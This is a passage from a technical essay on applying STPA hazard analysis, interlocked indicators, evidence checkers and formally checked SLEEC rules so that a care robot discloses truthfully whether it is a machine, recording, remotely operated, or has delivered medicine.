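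Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps.

**Analysts first list the losses and hazards.** A loss involves something that the people affected value. The care robot's maker might list harm to the patient's health (L1), loss of his privacy (L2) and loss of his justified trust in the robot (L3). A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions. The designers must have some control over this state, so "the patient believes the camera is off" does not qualify. These four states do:

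- H1: the robot deals with a person without having identified itself as a machine (L1, L3);
- H2: the camera is recording and the robot's signals do not show it (L2, L3);
- H3: an operator has access to the robot and its signals do not show it (L2, L3);
- H4: the robot's report of a delivery does not match where the medicine is (L1, L3).

Because the definition uses worst-case conditions, the team needs to know only whether a patient might undress in front of the robot, not how often.

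**The second step is to draw the control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains that each controller acts on a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. In the care robot, the decision layer controls the motors, speech and lights, and a remote operator can also control the robot directly. The patient is a controller too, because he decides whether to take a second pill or call for help. A false belief about the robot is an error in his process model.

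**Analysts then look for unsafe control actions.** A control action is normally a command, while information for a person counts as feedback. But a disclosure begins with a command, because the decision layer has to switch on a light or start the speech software. *AV-PsySafe* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) also includes feedback in its version of STPA for psychological harm from self-driving cars. In its example, a car swerves during a lane change and displays a message too generic for the driver to understand in time. The lack of clear information counts as an unsafe control action.

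Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sorts unsafe control actions into four types. The controller may not provide the action, provide it when doing so causes a hazard, provide it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon. For disclosures, the corresponding failures are a signal that is missing, false, too late or stopped too soon:

| Disclosure | Missing | False | Too late | Stopped too soon |
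|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a machine (H1) | It hands a visitor the pill box without identifying itself | A fixed "AI system" badge is on show while an operator speaks | It identifies itself after the patient has described his symptoms to "the nurse" | It gives one notice on the first day and no reminder to a patient with poor memory |
| The camera is recording (H2) | No light comes on | It closes its eyelids while a chest camera records | The light comes on after the patient has begun to undress | The light goes out at the charging station while recording continues |
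| An operator is connected (H3) | The ear lights do not change | It says "I'm working on my own" | It announces the operator on leaving the room | The lights change back when the operator stops moving the arm but keeps watching |
| The delivery succeeded or failed (H4) | It drops the box and says nothing | It reports success with the box behind the bed | It reports a failure hours after the dose was due | It shows "delivery failed" for ten seconds while the patient sleeps |

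A signal can also last too long. If the ear lights stay orange after the operator disconnects, the patient may believe someone can still hear him.

**The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen.** In the bottom failure in the operator's row, the decision layer stops the operator signal while the operator is still receiving video from the bedroom, which leads to H3. A programmer may have defined an operator session as a period in which movement commands arrive, or the networking software may have lost the message that the session was still open. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to consider cases in which the controller acts correctly but the action has no effect. For example, the lights may turn orange on time, but the patient can't see the colour because he has cataracts.

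### Four disclosure requirements

Each scenario suggests something that the requirement should include. The cataracts call for a spoken announcement as well as a light, and the operator who watches without moving the arm calls for a signal tied to access, not movement. Putting these together gives the maker four disclosure requirements:

1. **DR1, machine.** The robot tells each person aloud that it is a machine before it first asks them anything or hands them anything. It repeats this within three seconds whenever someone asks what it is or addresses it as a human being. Unless an operator is in control, it adds that AI is running it. *Test:* an unfamiliar visitor walks in during a delivery and then reads out fifty scripted remarks, some confused and some merely affectionate.
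2. **DR2, camera.** Before the robot stores or transmits its first image in a room, it says that its camera is on and lights a lamp beside the lens. The lamp stays lit throughout and goes out within one second of the last image. *Test:* a tester films the lamp through 100 starts and stops, including some at the charging station and some after a crash of the speech software, and compares the film with the times in the video data.
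3. **DR3, remote operator.** Within one second of an operator connecting, the ear lights turn orange and the robot begins to announce that a person is controlling it. The lights stay orange until the operator has lost access to the camera, microphone and motors, and change back within one second after that. *Test:* a tester compares the lights and announcement with the connection log during sessions in which the operator drives, only watches, or loses the network connection.
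4. **DR4, delivery.** Within ten seconds of ending a delivery attempt, the robot reports that the medicine is on the table, that it is not, or that it cannot tell. Unless it reports success, it repeats the report every five minutes until someone acknowledges it. *Test:* testers let the box fall, stick to a finger or lie hidden behind a tissue, and an observer who cannot hear the robot records where it is.

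The numbers are illustrative. DR3 allows only one second because an operator can see a great deal in ten, while a patient can usually wait ten seconds to learn about his tablets. Repeating a failure report every five minutes would be too slow for a medicine that is needed within minutes. A real maker would set the limits with a nurse and patients, and would also need to specify how many failures are acceptable in each test.

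DR4 tests truthfulness, so a robot that sincerely reports what its faulty vision software recorded still fails. The analysis does not solve the separate problem of how to design a robot that can meet these requirements.

### STPA on AI systems and self-driving cars

STPA grew out of work on conventional engineered systems such as aircraft, so it was unclear whether it would suit software that learns. Rismani and colleagues applied it to three AI systems: a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns how much insulin to inject, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They concluded that the main concepts and steps still apply, but that analysts have to allow for models with opaque workings and uncertain capabilities. The care robot's diagram should therefore include "the vision software recognises the pill box" as an assumption to test. The researchers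 also found that STPA helped them trace each potential harm to the people who could reduce it.

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) take a further step after STPA. They use the hazards of a system that shortlists job applicants to build an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets its stated claims.

*Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant trial for robots. Engineers from a Portuguese self-driving project applied the paper's method to a safety monitor that switches off automated driving when, for example, the car exceeds 40 km/h. None of them had used this family of methods before. They identified 6 losses, 9 hazards and 14 unsafe control actions, including switching off without warning. One hazard was silence after the monitor had intervened, which could leave the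 driver feeling abandoned. In response, the engineers set a goal that the system should confirm when an intervention is complete. DR4 sets a similar goal for deliveries.

In the trial, engineers new to the method completed the analysis and considered the results useful. But the method's creators met with them regularly during the work and judged the outcome themselves. The creators ran no experiments with drivers, so nobody knows whether the proposed notices would reduce stress or confusion.

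Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, proposes also using STPA on the talking characters that some cars have on their dashboards. Researchers are giving such characters the ability to discuss the driving. A passenger may ask one why the car braked and get a confident answer, although the character is separate from the driving system and is only guessing from what the car did. Hardin argues that this implied connection to the driving system is deceptive, but has not yet done the analysis.

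The same problem could arise in the care robot if a chatbot supplies its conversation and separate software drives the arm. Without access to the delivery record, the chatbot could still give a plausible answer to "Did you bring my tablets?" In STPA terms, the feedback path from the decision layer to the speech software is missing. Connecting the two can create another hazard if information flows both ways. In Hardin's example, a passenger's complaint that the car is too cautious makes it drive more aggressively.

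### Guesses, omissions and untested mitigations

Ratings of how likely people are to be misled are mostly guesses. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues found in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) that data on accidents with robots outside industry were very hard to obtain. They learned only from press reports that a shopping-mall security robot had bruised a child's leg. False beliefs are even harder to count, because a patient who never discovers a robot's hidden operator cannot report being misled.

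In the 2024 version of the self-driving method, the rating can depend heavily on one guess. Sirgabsou and colleagues combine severity, exposure and controllability into a rating from A, the least stringent, to D. They rate the swerving lane change as moderate in severity, high in exposure and simple to control, which gives an A. Yet in their scenario, the car refuses the driver's request to take over and he cannot understand its message. If an analyst called that "difficult to control", the rating would rise to C. The engineers in the 2026 trial also needed clearer guidance on judging exposure and controllability.

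Basic STPA avoids this problem because the team only has to determine whether a hazard could lead to a loss in the worst case. As a result, the team gets less help in deciding what to fix first. Ranking hazards by the seriousness of the loss is a reasonable substitute, and for the care robot it would put a false delivery report near the top.

Omissions are harder to deal with. In the lane-change example, the analysts left the other passengers outside the system and assumed a driver in an average psychological state. This sensibly kept the demonstration simple, but equivalent assumptions for a care robot would exclude a patient with dementia and his visiting grandchild. The participants in the EHAZOP trial were the paper's five authors. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a formal structure for checking whether a set of scenarios is complete, but the scenarios will still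 omit anyone the analysts left out of the control structure. Winfield and Winkle's advice to involve potential users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds addresses this more directly, particularly if the team also invites people who will meet the robot without having chosen it.

A completed table also doesn't show that a mitigation works. Hardin mentions an experiment that split a car's voice assistant into two, one for driving and one for entertainment. The split made no significant difference to people's trust, although it seems a sensible way to make clear what information each assistant has. It may still have improved people's understanding, which is different from trust, but filling in another column of the table could not have settled that.

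Defenders of hazard analysis can reply that it is not meant to do this. Leveson and Thomas present its results as material for writing requirements, shaping the design and defining test cases. On that view, the table is only meant to produce DR1 to DR4, and engineers can then use proofs, tests and studies with patients to find out whether the robot meets these requirements and whether they are the right ones. This is a good answer to the complaint about untested mitigations but a weaker one to the complaint about omissions, because engineers who test only against the requirements will not look for a hazard that nobody listed.

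## Designs that tie a robot's statements to its actual state

A maker could try to meet DR1 to DR4 in many ways, some of them fragile. For example, a programmer could have the camera software switch on the lamp whenever it starts recording, but this fails if someone later rewrites the software and leaves out that step. Sturdier designs make the signal depend directly on the state it reports.

Four designs tie the care robot's statements to its actual state: a lamp wired to the camera, an operator signal triggered by the operator's connection, speech generated from recorded facts, and a separate checker that blocks claims without evidence. All four can fail, and engineers have two main ways to find out how. In an inspection, they search the drawings and code for any way the signal could differ from the robot's actual state. In fault injection, they deliberately break something, such as a cable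 or a program, and check whether what the robot tells people is still true.

### A camera lamp on the camera's power line

The line that powers the camera's sensor can also power the lamp beside the lens, so that the camera cannot run without sending current to the lamp. Because the two are wired together, no program on the robot can override this, whatever its privileges. Engineers call this arrangement an interlock. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when the door opens, whatever the timer is doing.

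When software controls a camera's indicator lamp, a program issues one command for the camera and another for the lamp, so a bug or an intruder can drop the lamp command and leave the camera running with the lamp off. TidBITS's *What's New in Apple's Platform Security Guide* notes that some older Mac webcams with such lamps could run without lighting them.

Apple took an intermediate approach in the MacBook Neo, a laptop that shows a green dot on its screen instead of lighting a lamp. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* states that the design should stop untrusted software from using the camera without showing the dot, even if it has the highest privileges in the operating system. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera* (2026) quotes the developer Guilherme Rambo, who explains that the code that draws the dot runs in an isolated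 part of the chip, under its own small operating system, and writes directly to the screen hardware. Rambo considers the design "almost as secure" as a hardware light. The design also indicates microphone use, which an ordinary camera lamp does not.

In *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the system really well designed. Several commenters on his post would still prefer a wired lamp. One points out that a full-screen program could surround the dot with green so that nobody notices it.

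A robot with a screen for a face could use either approach, but the wired lamp is much easier to check because an assessor needs only a circuit diagram and a meter. Checking the isolated code would require the chip maker's cooperation, and the maker of a care robot probably buys its chips from another company.

A wired lamp is less useful on a robot than on a laptop because many robots steer by camera. The lamp would be lit whenever such a robot moved, and the patient would soon stop noticing it. It would also show only that the camera has power, whereas DR2 is about storing or transmitting images.

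Astro, Amazon's wheeled home robot, has two indicator lights. A green light on its periscope comes on when it streams video to the cloud. Astro processes its navigation data on the device, so its cameras can be on when the green light is off. A separate button cuts power to the microphones, cameras and navigation sensors and turns on a red light. Astro cannot move without those sensors, so a care robot built this way could not make a delivery while its sensors were off for the patient's privacy.

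The care robot's maker could avoid this by using coarse depth sensors for steering and leaving the colour camera unpowered until the robot has to inspect the bedside table. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation in *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, after designing a privacy-aware home robot with 15 households. They advise makers to rely on low-detail sensors for routine work, to signal clearly when sensors are on, and to provide a physical cover. If the patient can close the cover by hand, he doesn't have to trust the robot's wiring.

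The wire guarantees that the lamp gets power, but the lamp may have burnt out. One of Schneier's commenters suggests powering the lamp first, using a light sensor to confirm that it is lit, and only then powering the camera. A burnt-out lamp would then disable the camera, which protects the patient's privacy but leaves the robot unable to check its deliveries until someone replaces a cheap part. A camera can also take a picture in a fraction of a second, so the lamp may go off before anyone notices it. A small timing circuit can keep the lamp on for another half second, which is still within DR2's limit.

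To inspect this design, an engineer traces the power line on the diagram and then on a production robot, because the two can differ. To inject faults, the engineer unplugs the lamp and tells the robot to record, then installs altered camera software that tries to record with the lamp off. The 100 filmed starts and stops in DR2 would probably never include a dead lamp.

### An operator signal triggered by the connection

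If the care robot's remote operator had to press a button to announce each session, disclosure would depend on the operator remembering to press it.

A better design routes all outgoing video and sound and all incoming commands through a single gateway program. When someone tries to connect, the gateway turns the ear lights orange and starts the announcement. It opens the connection only after confirming that the lights are drawing current. This is stricter than DR3, which allows up to a second of unannounced watching.

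Published accounts of 1X's NEO show how much depends on the choice of trigger. The accounts agree that the rings at NEO's ears change for an operator, but they differ about when:

- while the operator is connected, according to Smartmania;
- when remote control is active, according to a statement that Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* attributes to 1X;
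- when the operator has permission to take over, according to BGR.

An operator may not get permission, connect and start moving the robot's arm all at the same moment. Suppose the operator gets permission at 9:00, connects at 9:10 and first moves the arm at 9:15. If a light is tied to movement, the operator could watch the patient for five minutes before it came on. If it is tied to permission, it would be on for ten minutes before the operator connected, and the patient might learn to ignore it.

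People other than operators can also connect. Smartmania reports that owners can drive NEO from anywhere in the world, and Humanoid Guide's *1X NEO* lists remote check-ins among the functions of the owner's app. If the maker programs the signal only for its own operators, it will not alert a patient when a daughter looks in through the camera or a technician logs in to fix a fault.

Amazon's Astro shows people nearby when remote viewing is happening and lets them stop it. Before a session starts, the robot displays a notice, and anyone nearby has a short time to cancel. During the session, the green light is on, the screen shows what the camera is sending, and a button on the screen ends the session. People cannot cancel in advance when Astro is in Away mode or is investigating something it has detected. The Away mode exception makes sense for an empty house, but if the daughter sets Away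 mode as she leaves while her father is asleep upstairs, he cannot cancel a session before it starts.

The most likely failure is a route to the camera images that bypasses the gateway, such as a maintenance login, so an inspector should list every route by which images can leave the robot. Fault injection can test for many of the other failures. Testers connect through each type of account, watch without moving anything, pull out the network cable mid-session, freeze the decision layer and unplug an ear light. The operator should get no picture while the ear light is unplugged. When the network is down, the gateway can't determine whether the operator will reconnect, so it should close the session after a few seconds and only then change the lights back.

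### Speech generated from recorded facts

A chatbot without access to the delivery record cannot reliably report whether the tablets arrived. One remedy is to keep the facts in the decision layer and use a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, only to put them into words. The model turns a short record such as "delivery: failed; reason: box dropped; place: hall" into "I'm sorry, I dropped your tablets in the hall." Safety engineers often divide systems this way, keeping critical decisions in a small part that they can examine closely.

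*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes how to organise a robot that can explain itself. A decision-making agent holds beliefs about itself and its surroundings, long-term goals, and the goals it is currently pursuing. Engineers write its plans in advance, and it chooses among them according to its beliefs. A second component, the Explainer, stores the sensor readings, the beliefs the agent drew from them, and the plan those beliefs triggered. Neural networks do only narrow jobs, such as recognising objects in images. Crucially, all of the robot's information must reach the agent and the Explainer, so other parts may exchange data directly only if both receive it at the same time.

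Their example is a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste. On its way to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why, the Explainer builds the answer from the sensor reading, the resulting belief and the rule against collisions. The rover could also show a picture of the supposed obstacle, so that the operator can judge whether there was one.

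An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The Explainer then has the agent try out the instruction internally, without moving, and reports that it failed because X is too close to a drum. Luckcuck and colleagues expect that existing agents would need to be modified to do this.

These two abilities would bring the care robot much closer to levels 3 and 4 of IEEE 7001. Routing the operator's commands through the same components would also solve the problem of the opened drawer, because the robot would have a record that a person opened it. However, the paper gives only a worked example and leaves building the system to future work. This structure also lets engineers try to prove properties of the agent's decisions.

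A language model that words the facts still needs instructions. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, examined the prompts, or written instructions, in ten selected studies of social robots with language models. None of the prompts described the limits of the robot's body and senses, and none had the robot disclose that it used a language model. The researchers propose eight components for such a prompt:

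| Component | Studies that included it, out of ten | Possible wording for the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 9 | "You provide the voice of a care robot." |
| Capability boundary | 0 | "You cannot see the table. Use only the delivery record." |
| Transparency | 0 | "If someone takes you for a human being, correct them at once." |
| Task | 6 | "Tell the patient what the delivery record contains." |
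| Expectation and failure protocol | about 5 | "If the record is empty, say that you cannot tell." |
| Privacy | 2 | "Never repeat one visitor's conversation to another." |
| User adaptation | 3 | "Use short sentences. The patient is hard of hearing." |
| Ethical red lines | 3 | "Never suggest changing a dose." |

The two components that nobody included matter most for honest disclosure. Ashok and colleagues offer the list as an aid to design and reporting, but have not yet tested it on different robots.

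A prompt also can't guarantee that a model will keep to the record. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that it was an AI assistant and gave it remarks likely to draw humanlike replies. People judged about 17 per cent of its replies impossible for a machine to say truthfully. Current models follow instructions much better, so the figure is only of historical interest, but a model may still turn "box on table" into "I've put your tablets by your glasses and checked the dose."

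Testers can check this design by falsifying the robot's memory. A tester puts the pill box on the table, changes the delivery record to "failed" and asks about the tablets in fifty different ways. The robot will report a failure every time if its speech depends on the record, but will sometimes report success if the language model is guessing, because deliveries usually succeed. The tester then deletes the record, and the robot should say that it cannot tell whether the tablets were delivered.

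The robot passes the first part of this test by saying something false, which is the correct result because the test measures honesty rather than truthfulness. By the same logic, the robot would relay an error from its vision software to the patient uncorrected.

### A checker that demands evidence

To catch errors like that, a maker can put a separate checker between the speech software and the loudspeaker. It works through each sentence before the robot speaks:

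1. It picks out any claim on a list of claims that need evidence.
2. It looks up what evidence the claim requires. For "delivered", this might be an image, taken after the gripper opened, that shows the pill box on the table.
3. It obtains that evidence itself, without relying on the decision layer's record.
4. It lets the sentence through, or replaces it with a weaker one that the evidence supports.

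Chemical plants use the same principle. One controller runs the reactor, and a separate device does nothing except shut it down if the pressure gets too high. The checker similarly does not control where the robot goes or what it does. Because it does so little, engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a language model.

Some claims can't be supported by any evidence. A robot that says "I took these tablets myself last winter" is claiming a human experience that it can't have had, so the checker should block the sentence without looking for a picture. Such sentences are hard to recognise. Gros and colleagues had people rate whether a machine could truthfully give the reply in each of 880 short exchanges, then trained filters to predict the ratings. Their better filters scored about 0.8 on a measure for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the researchers considered fairly low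 for use in a product. One of the best caught 84 per cent of the impossible replies, but only 41 per cent of the replies it flagged were impossible, so a robot using it would often refuse to say harmless things.

Newer models would probably do better than these filters from 2022, but disagreement among the raters limits any filter. Even a hypothetical filter with access to how the raters as a group tended to judge each reply would have been right only 87 per cent of the time. People can agree on whether a box is on a table, but they don't agree on whether a machine can truthfully say that it is happy to see someone. A maker should therefore keep strict evidence rules for the four facts and treat the filter for human experience as a useful extra.

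The checker can also miss indirect claims. "You're all set" doesn't mention a delivery, but a patient who hears it at the bedside, or sees the robot nod, will assume that his tablets are there. The maker could forbid the language model to mention deliveries at all and have the robot report them in a few fixed sentences, which the checker can recognise without interpreting anything. Gestures and lights that suggest success also have to pass through the checker.

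To test the checker, engineers give it old images, pictures of folded tissues and unusually worded claims. They also crash the checker, because a badly designed robot might keep speaking without it.

### One dirty lens

The checker is useful only if it tends to be right when the rest of the robot is wrong. Engineers call this independence. The main threat to it is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections at once.

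Suppose the care robot has a single camera, which both the policy (the software that chooses its actions) and the checker use. The daughter moves the robot with hand cream on her fingers and leaves a pale smear on the lens. That evening the pill box falls behind the bed. The policy's vision software mistakes the smear for the box and records "box on table", so the speech software proposes "Your tablets are on the table." The checker takes a new picture, finds the same pale shape in the same place and approves the sentence, so the patient misses his dose even though every program worked as designed.

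Some invented numbers show how misleading separate tests could be. Take 1,000 deliveries in which the box misses the table. The lens is dirty in 100 of them, and each program then wrongly sees a box 90 per cent of the time. In the other 900, with a clean lens, each makes this mistake only once in 90 cases. Each program is therefore wrong in 90 + 10 = 100 cases, or 10 per cent. An engineer who tested the two separately and assumed independence would multiply the rates:

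$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

That predicts 10 false reports in 1,000 failed deliveries. But both programs are usually wrong on the same occasions, when the lens is dirty:

$$0.1 \times 0.9^2 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{90}\right)^2 \approx 0.081$$

The true number is about 81, eight times the estimate, and almost all of them come from the dirty lens. This calculation still assumes that the two programs err independently once the lens is dirty. If they run the same vision software, they will make the same mistakes on the same images, so the checker will catch none of them and the number will rise to about 100.

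Perception errors spread this way in real machines. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, so its planning software made the car pull over instead of staying stopped.

A second camera would help less than one might expect, because both cameras can fail for the same reason. If somebody wipes both lenses with the same greasy cloth, both get dirty. If the maker trained both vision programs on the same photographs, both may mistake a folded tissue for the box. If both programs define "delivered" too loosely, adding hardware won't correct the error.

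A different kind of sensor is better, such as a switch under a tray on the bedside table, which would register the weight of the box even with hand cream on the lens. A force sensor in the robot's wrist may cost less, but it would register the same loss of weight whether the box landed on the table or behind the bed. The tray can also give a false reading, for example if a patient leaves a book on it, but this will rarely happen while the lens is smeared.

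The robot can also test its camera before each check by looking at a small printed pattern on its gripper. If it can't read the pattern, the checker treats the camera as having provided no evidence. The pattern has to appear in the part of the image where the table will be, because otherwise a smear on the lens could obscure the table but not the pattern.

In the fault-injection test, testers deliberately smear the robot's lens, hide the box and check what the robot reports. The test takes a few minutes, and testing the policy and the checker separately cannot replace it.

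### When the evidence is missing

Once the checker has blocked "delivered", the robot needs a safe default, which is the state a system falls into when something fails. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so the train stops if a hose bursts. It is less obvious what the safe default should be for a robot's statement.

DR4 rules out silence because it can mislead even though it asserts nothing. A patient who usually hears a report after each trip will interpret its absence, perhaps as a sign that the robot hasn't made the trip yet. If he doesn't hear well, he may assume that he missed the announcement.

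"I do not know" is usually better for deliveries, but a robot that gave this answer after every trip would be useless, even though it would never report a false success. The answer can also be false, such as when it conceals a clear record of a dropped box in the robot's memory. The checker should therefore allow doubt only when the evidence is missing, and engineers should count how often that happens. A patient who hears only that the robot is unsure may ask for the tablets again and take two doses. "I can't confirm that your tablets are on the table. Please look before you take any more" is safer, although a patient with dementia will need the robot to call a carer.

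Stopping is appropriate when the next action would make matters worse. If the gateway can't show that someone is connected, it should refuse the connection. But a robot that is carrying hot tea should put the cup down before it stops, and cutting off an operator who is helping a patient after a fall could be dangerous. So the default has to vary with the fact:

| Fact | What may be uncertain | Reasonable default | Price |
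|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Whether software or a person is in control | "I am a machine. A person may be controlling me." | Needless worry when nobody is connected |
| Camera | Whether the lamp works | Cut the camera's power | No camera check of the delivery |
| Remote operator | Whether the session is still open | Close it, finish any movement that is unsafe to interrupt, then stop | The operator may lose the robot in the middle of a task |
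| Delivery | Whether the medicine is on the table | Report the doubt and ask someone to look | More calls to the carer |

The maker should decide these defaults with a nurse and with patients, because the drawbacks affect them. It must also ensure that the defaults work when the main software has crashed. A recorded sentence on a separate chip is crude, but it can play without a language model running.

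### Delay, stilted speech and lost explanations

After a delivery, the robot may need six or seven of the ten seconds that DR4 allows to move its arm out of the way, read the pattern on its gripper, photograph the table and consult the tray. Time limits are harder to meet in conversation. A language model can start speaking before it has finished composing a sentence, but a checker needs the whole sentence first, because "Your tablets are on the table" and "Your tablets are on the table in the hall" start the same way. DR1 gives the robot three seconds to answer someone who takes it for a nurse. Fixed sentences help here, since engineers can approve them in advance.

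Fixed sentences also make the robot sound mechanical. Some patients will dislike this, and a lonely patient may prefer a robot that chats. Less natural speech may usefully remind people that they are talking to a machine, though this is a guess.

Strict checking limits the robot most when it has to explain something. Suppose a patient asks why he has to take a tablet with food. The robot's memory has nothing about this, but an unrestricted language model could probably give a helpful answer. A checker that required evidence from the robot's own sensors would block that answer. The sensible compromise is to apply the strict rules only to claims about the robot and its actions, and to handle medical information under separate rules, perhaps by having the robot read from the leaflet in the packet.

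Other explanations aren't in the robot's memory. The patient may ask why the robot mistook a tissue for his pill box, but the record shows only that the vision network classified the tissue as a pill box. A language model could supply a plausible reason, such as poor light, but the robot would have no evidence for it. The record supports only a disappointing answer, such as "My camera software got it wrong, and I don't know why."

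A robot built around a vision-language-action model cannot generate its statements from recorded facts, because the network keeps no such record. The wired lamp and the gateway would still work, since neither depends on how the robot chooses its movements. A checker with a tray switch would also work, and it could provide the missing record for deliveries.

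## Writing honesty rules in logic and proving that a program keeps them

An inspector who smears a lens or unplugs a lamp tests one fault at a time. If part of a robot is an ordinary program, engineers can sometimes prove that no sequence of events will make that part break a rule. They first have to write the rule in a language that a computer can check.

### When, then, unless

DR1 to DR4 are written in English, which makes it easy to miss an exception. SLEEC rules, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, have the form "when this happens, then do that, unless some condition holds", so exceptions always go in the "unless" clause. The format is simple enough for lawyers, ethicists and doctors to write rules themselves.

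The usual example comes from a nursing home. When a user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this into logic, which in slightly simplified form reads:

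$$(a \land d \rightarrow o)\ \land\ (a \land \neg d \land \neg h \rightarrow n \land s)\ \land\ (a \land \neg d \land h \rightarrow o)$$

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The robot senses whether the user asks (a), is dressed (d) and is highly distressed (h). Its possible duties are to open the curtains (o), not to open them (n) and to explain (s).

A rule with "unless" can leave open what happens when the exception applies. Troquard and colleagues give the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It means that Ana attends if she isn't in Rome, but it leaves open what she does if she is, because she might join remotely. Similarly, "report a fault unless the patient is asleep" doesn't determine what the robot does while he sleeps. Adding an "in which case" clause specifies this. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, argue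 that "unless" can still cause inconsistencies, and they replace it with "if, else if, else". In the curtain example, both versions give the same instructions.

Someone also has to decide what counts as "undressed". Assadi and Inverardi let the user score garments between 0 and 1 and set a threshold. In their example, a top scores 0.4, trousers score 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, so a person wearing both is dressed, while a person wearing one sock and a hat is not. This gives the program a definite answer, but that answer can be wrong if the scores are. For the care robot, "asleep" is the difficult word to define, since a patient with his eyes closed may be listening to the radio.

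### Searching a set of rules for contradictions

Rules that are sensible individually can be impossible to follow together. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a home robot called ALMI for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of its draft rules concern emergencies:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
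- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose a man falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule requires a call by the third minute after his fall, but the second forbids one until the fourth, so no robot can obey both. The researchers propose shortening the ban to one minute.

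The second rule also fails when the man is unconscious. He can't assent, so the robot treats his silence as a refusal and doesn't call. The researchers fix this by applying the ban only if the person is responsive. The maker then has to give the robot a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

Two sets of tools check for such problems automatically. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into tock-CSP, a notation that describes a system as a sequence of events, with an event called "tock" marking each unit of time. A model checker then explores the possible sequences and looks for pairs of rules that conflict or in which one makes the other redundant.

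LEGOS-SLEEC instead checks the whole set of rules together. It translates the rules and the question about them into one large logical formula, then uses a satisfiability checker, a program that searches for any situation that would make the formula true. If none exists, the tool traces the contradiction back to the rules responsible. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, list five problems that it can detect:

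- *Vacuous conflict:* triggering the rule always leads to a violation.
- *Situational conflict:* triggering the rule leads to a violation in some situations, as with the fall and the smoke alarm.
- *Redundancy:* removing the rule would not allow any new behaviour.
- *Over-restrictiveness:* the rules make some desirable behaviour impossible, such as calling help for an unconscious man.
- *Insufficiency:* the robot can obey every rule and still do something undesirable.

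The developers had previously applied the tool's components to nine case studies, including care robots, factory robots and drones that detect tree disease. To find out what users needed, they recruited eight people, including a doctor, a lawyer, an ethicist and two engineers, and had them write rules for systems whose capabilities the developers described. The participants wrote 233 rules, and the analysis found 40 problems, about one for every six rules, so even careful experts evidently produce rule sets that need checking.

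Participants complained that the explanations contained too much irrelevant detail, so the developers shortened them. Four people then tried the old and new versions, and all four resolved problems faster with the new one. But each person worked on different cases with the two versions, and the new version also completed rules automatically as people typed. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the shorter explanations made people faster.

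### A fault report at five in the morning

DR4 requires the care robot to report a failed delivery within ten seconds. A nurse on the design team adds that the robot must not wake the patient. As SLEEC rules, the two duties might look like this:

```
N1  when DeliveryFailed then AnnounceFault within 10 seconds
N2  when PatientFallsAsleep then not AnnounceFault within 8 hours
```

The patient falls asleep at 22:00. At 05:00 the robot brings his morning tablets and drops them in the hall. N1 requires an announcement within ten seconds, and N2 forbids one until 06:00. This is a situational conflict, because it arises only if a delivery fails during the night.

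The team first adds an exception to N1, so that the robot messages a carer if the patient is asleep. This removes the conflict but creates an insufficiency, because the carer may be asleep too, and the patient could get up and look for his tablets without knowing they are on the hall floor. So the team adds a third rule, which requires the robot to announce any unreported fault within ten seconds of the patient waking.

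The third rule causes a new conflict. If the patient wakes at 05:30, the robot has to tell him immediately, but N2 still forbids it for another half an hour. The team had written "eight hours" when it meant "while he is asleep". Since the exception in N1 already keeps the robot quiet at night, the team can delete N2 altogether. It also adds a case for medicine that can't wait:

```
N1  when DeliveryFailed then AnnounceFault within 10 seconds
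    unless patientAsleep then MessageCarer within 10 seconds
    unless (patientAsleep and doseUrgent) then WakePatient within 10 seconds
N3  when PatientWakes and faultUnreported then AnnounceFault within 10 seconds
```

If several exceptions apply, the last one takes priority, so an urgent dose wakes the patient. A tool can find the contradictions, but the nurse has to decide which medicines justify waking someone. DR4 needs a matching change, because as originally written it would make the robot repeat a failure report at the bedside every five minutes all night.

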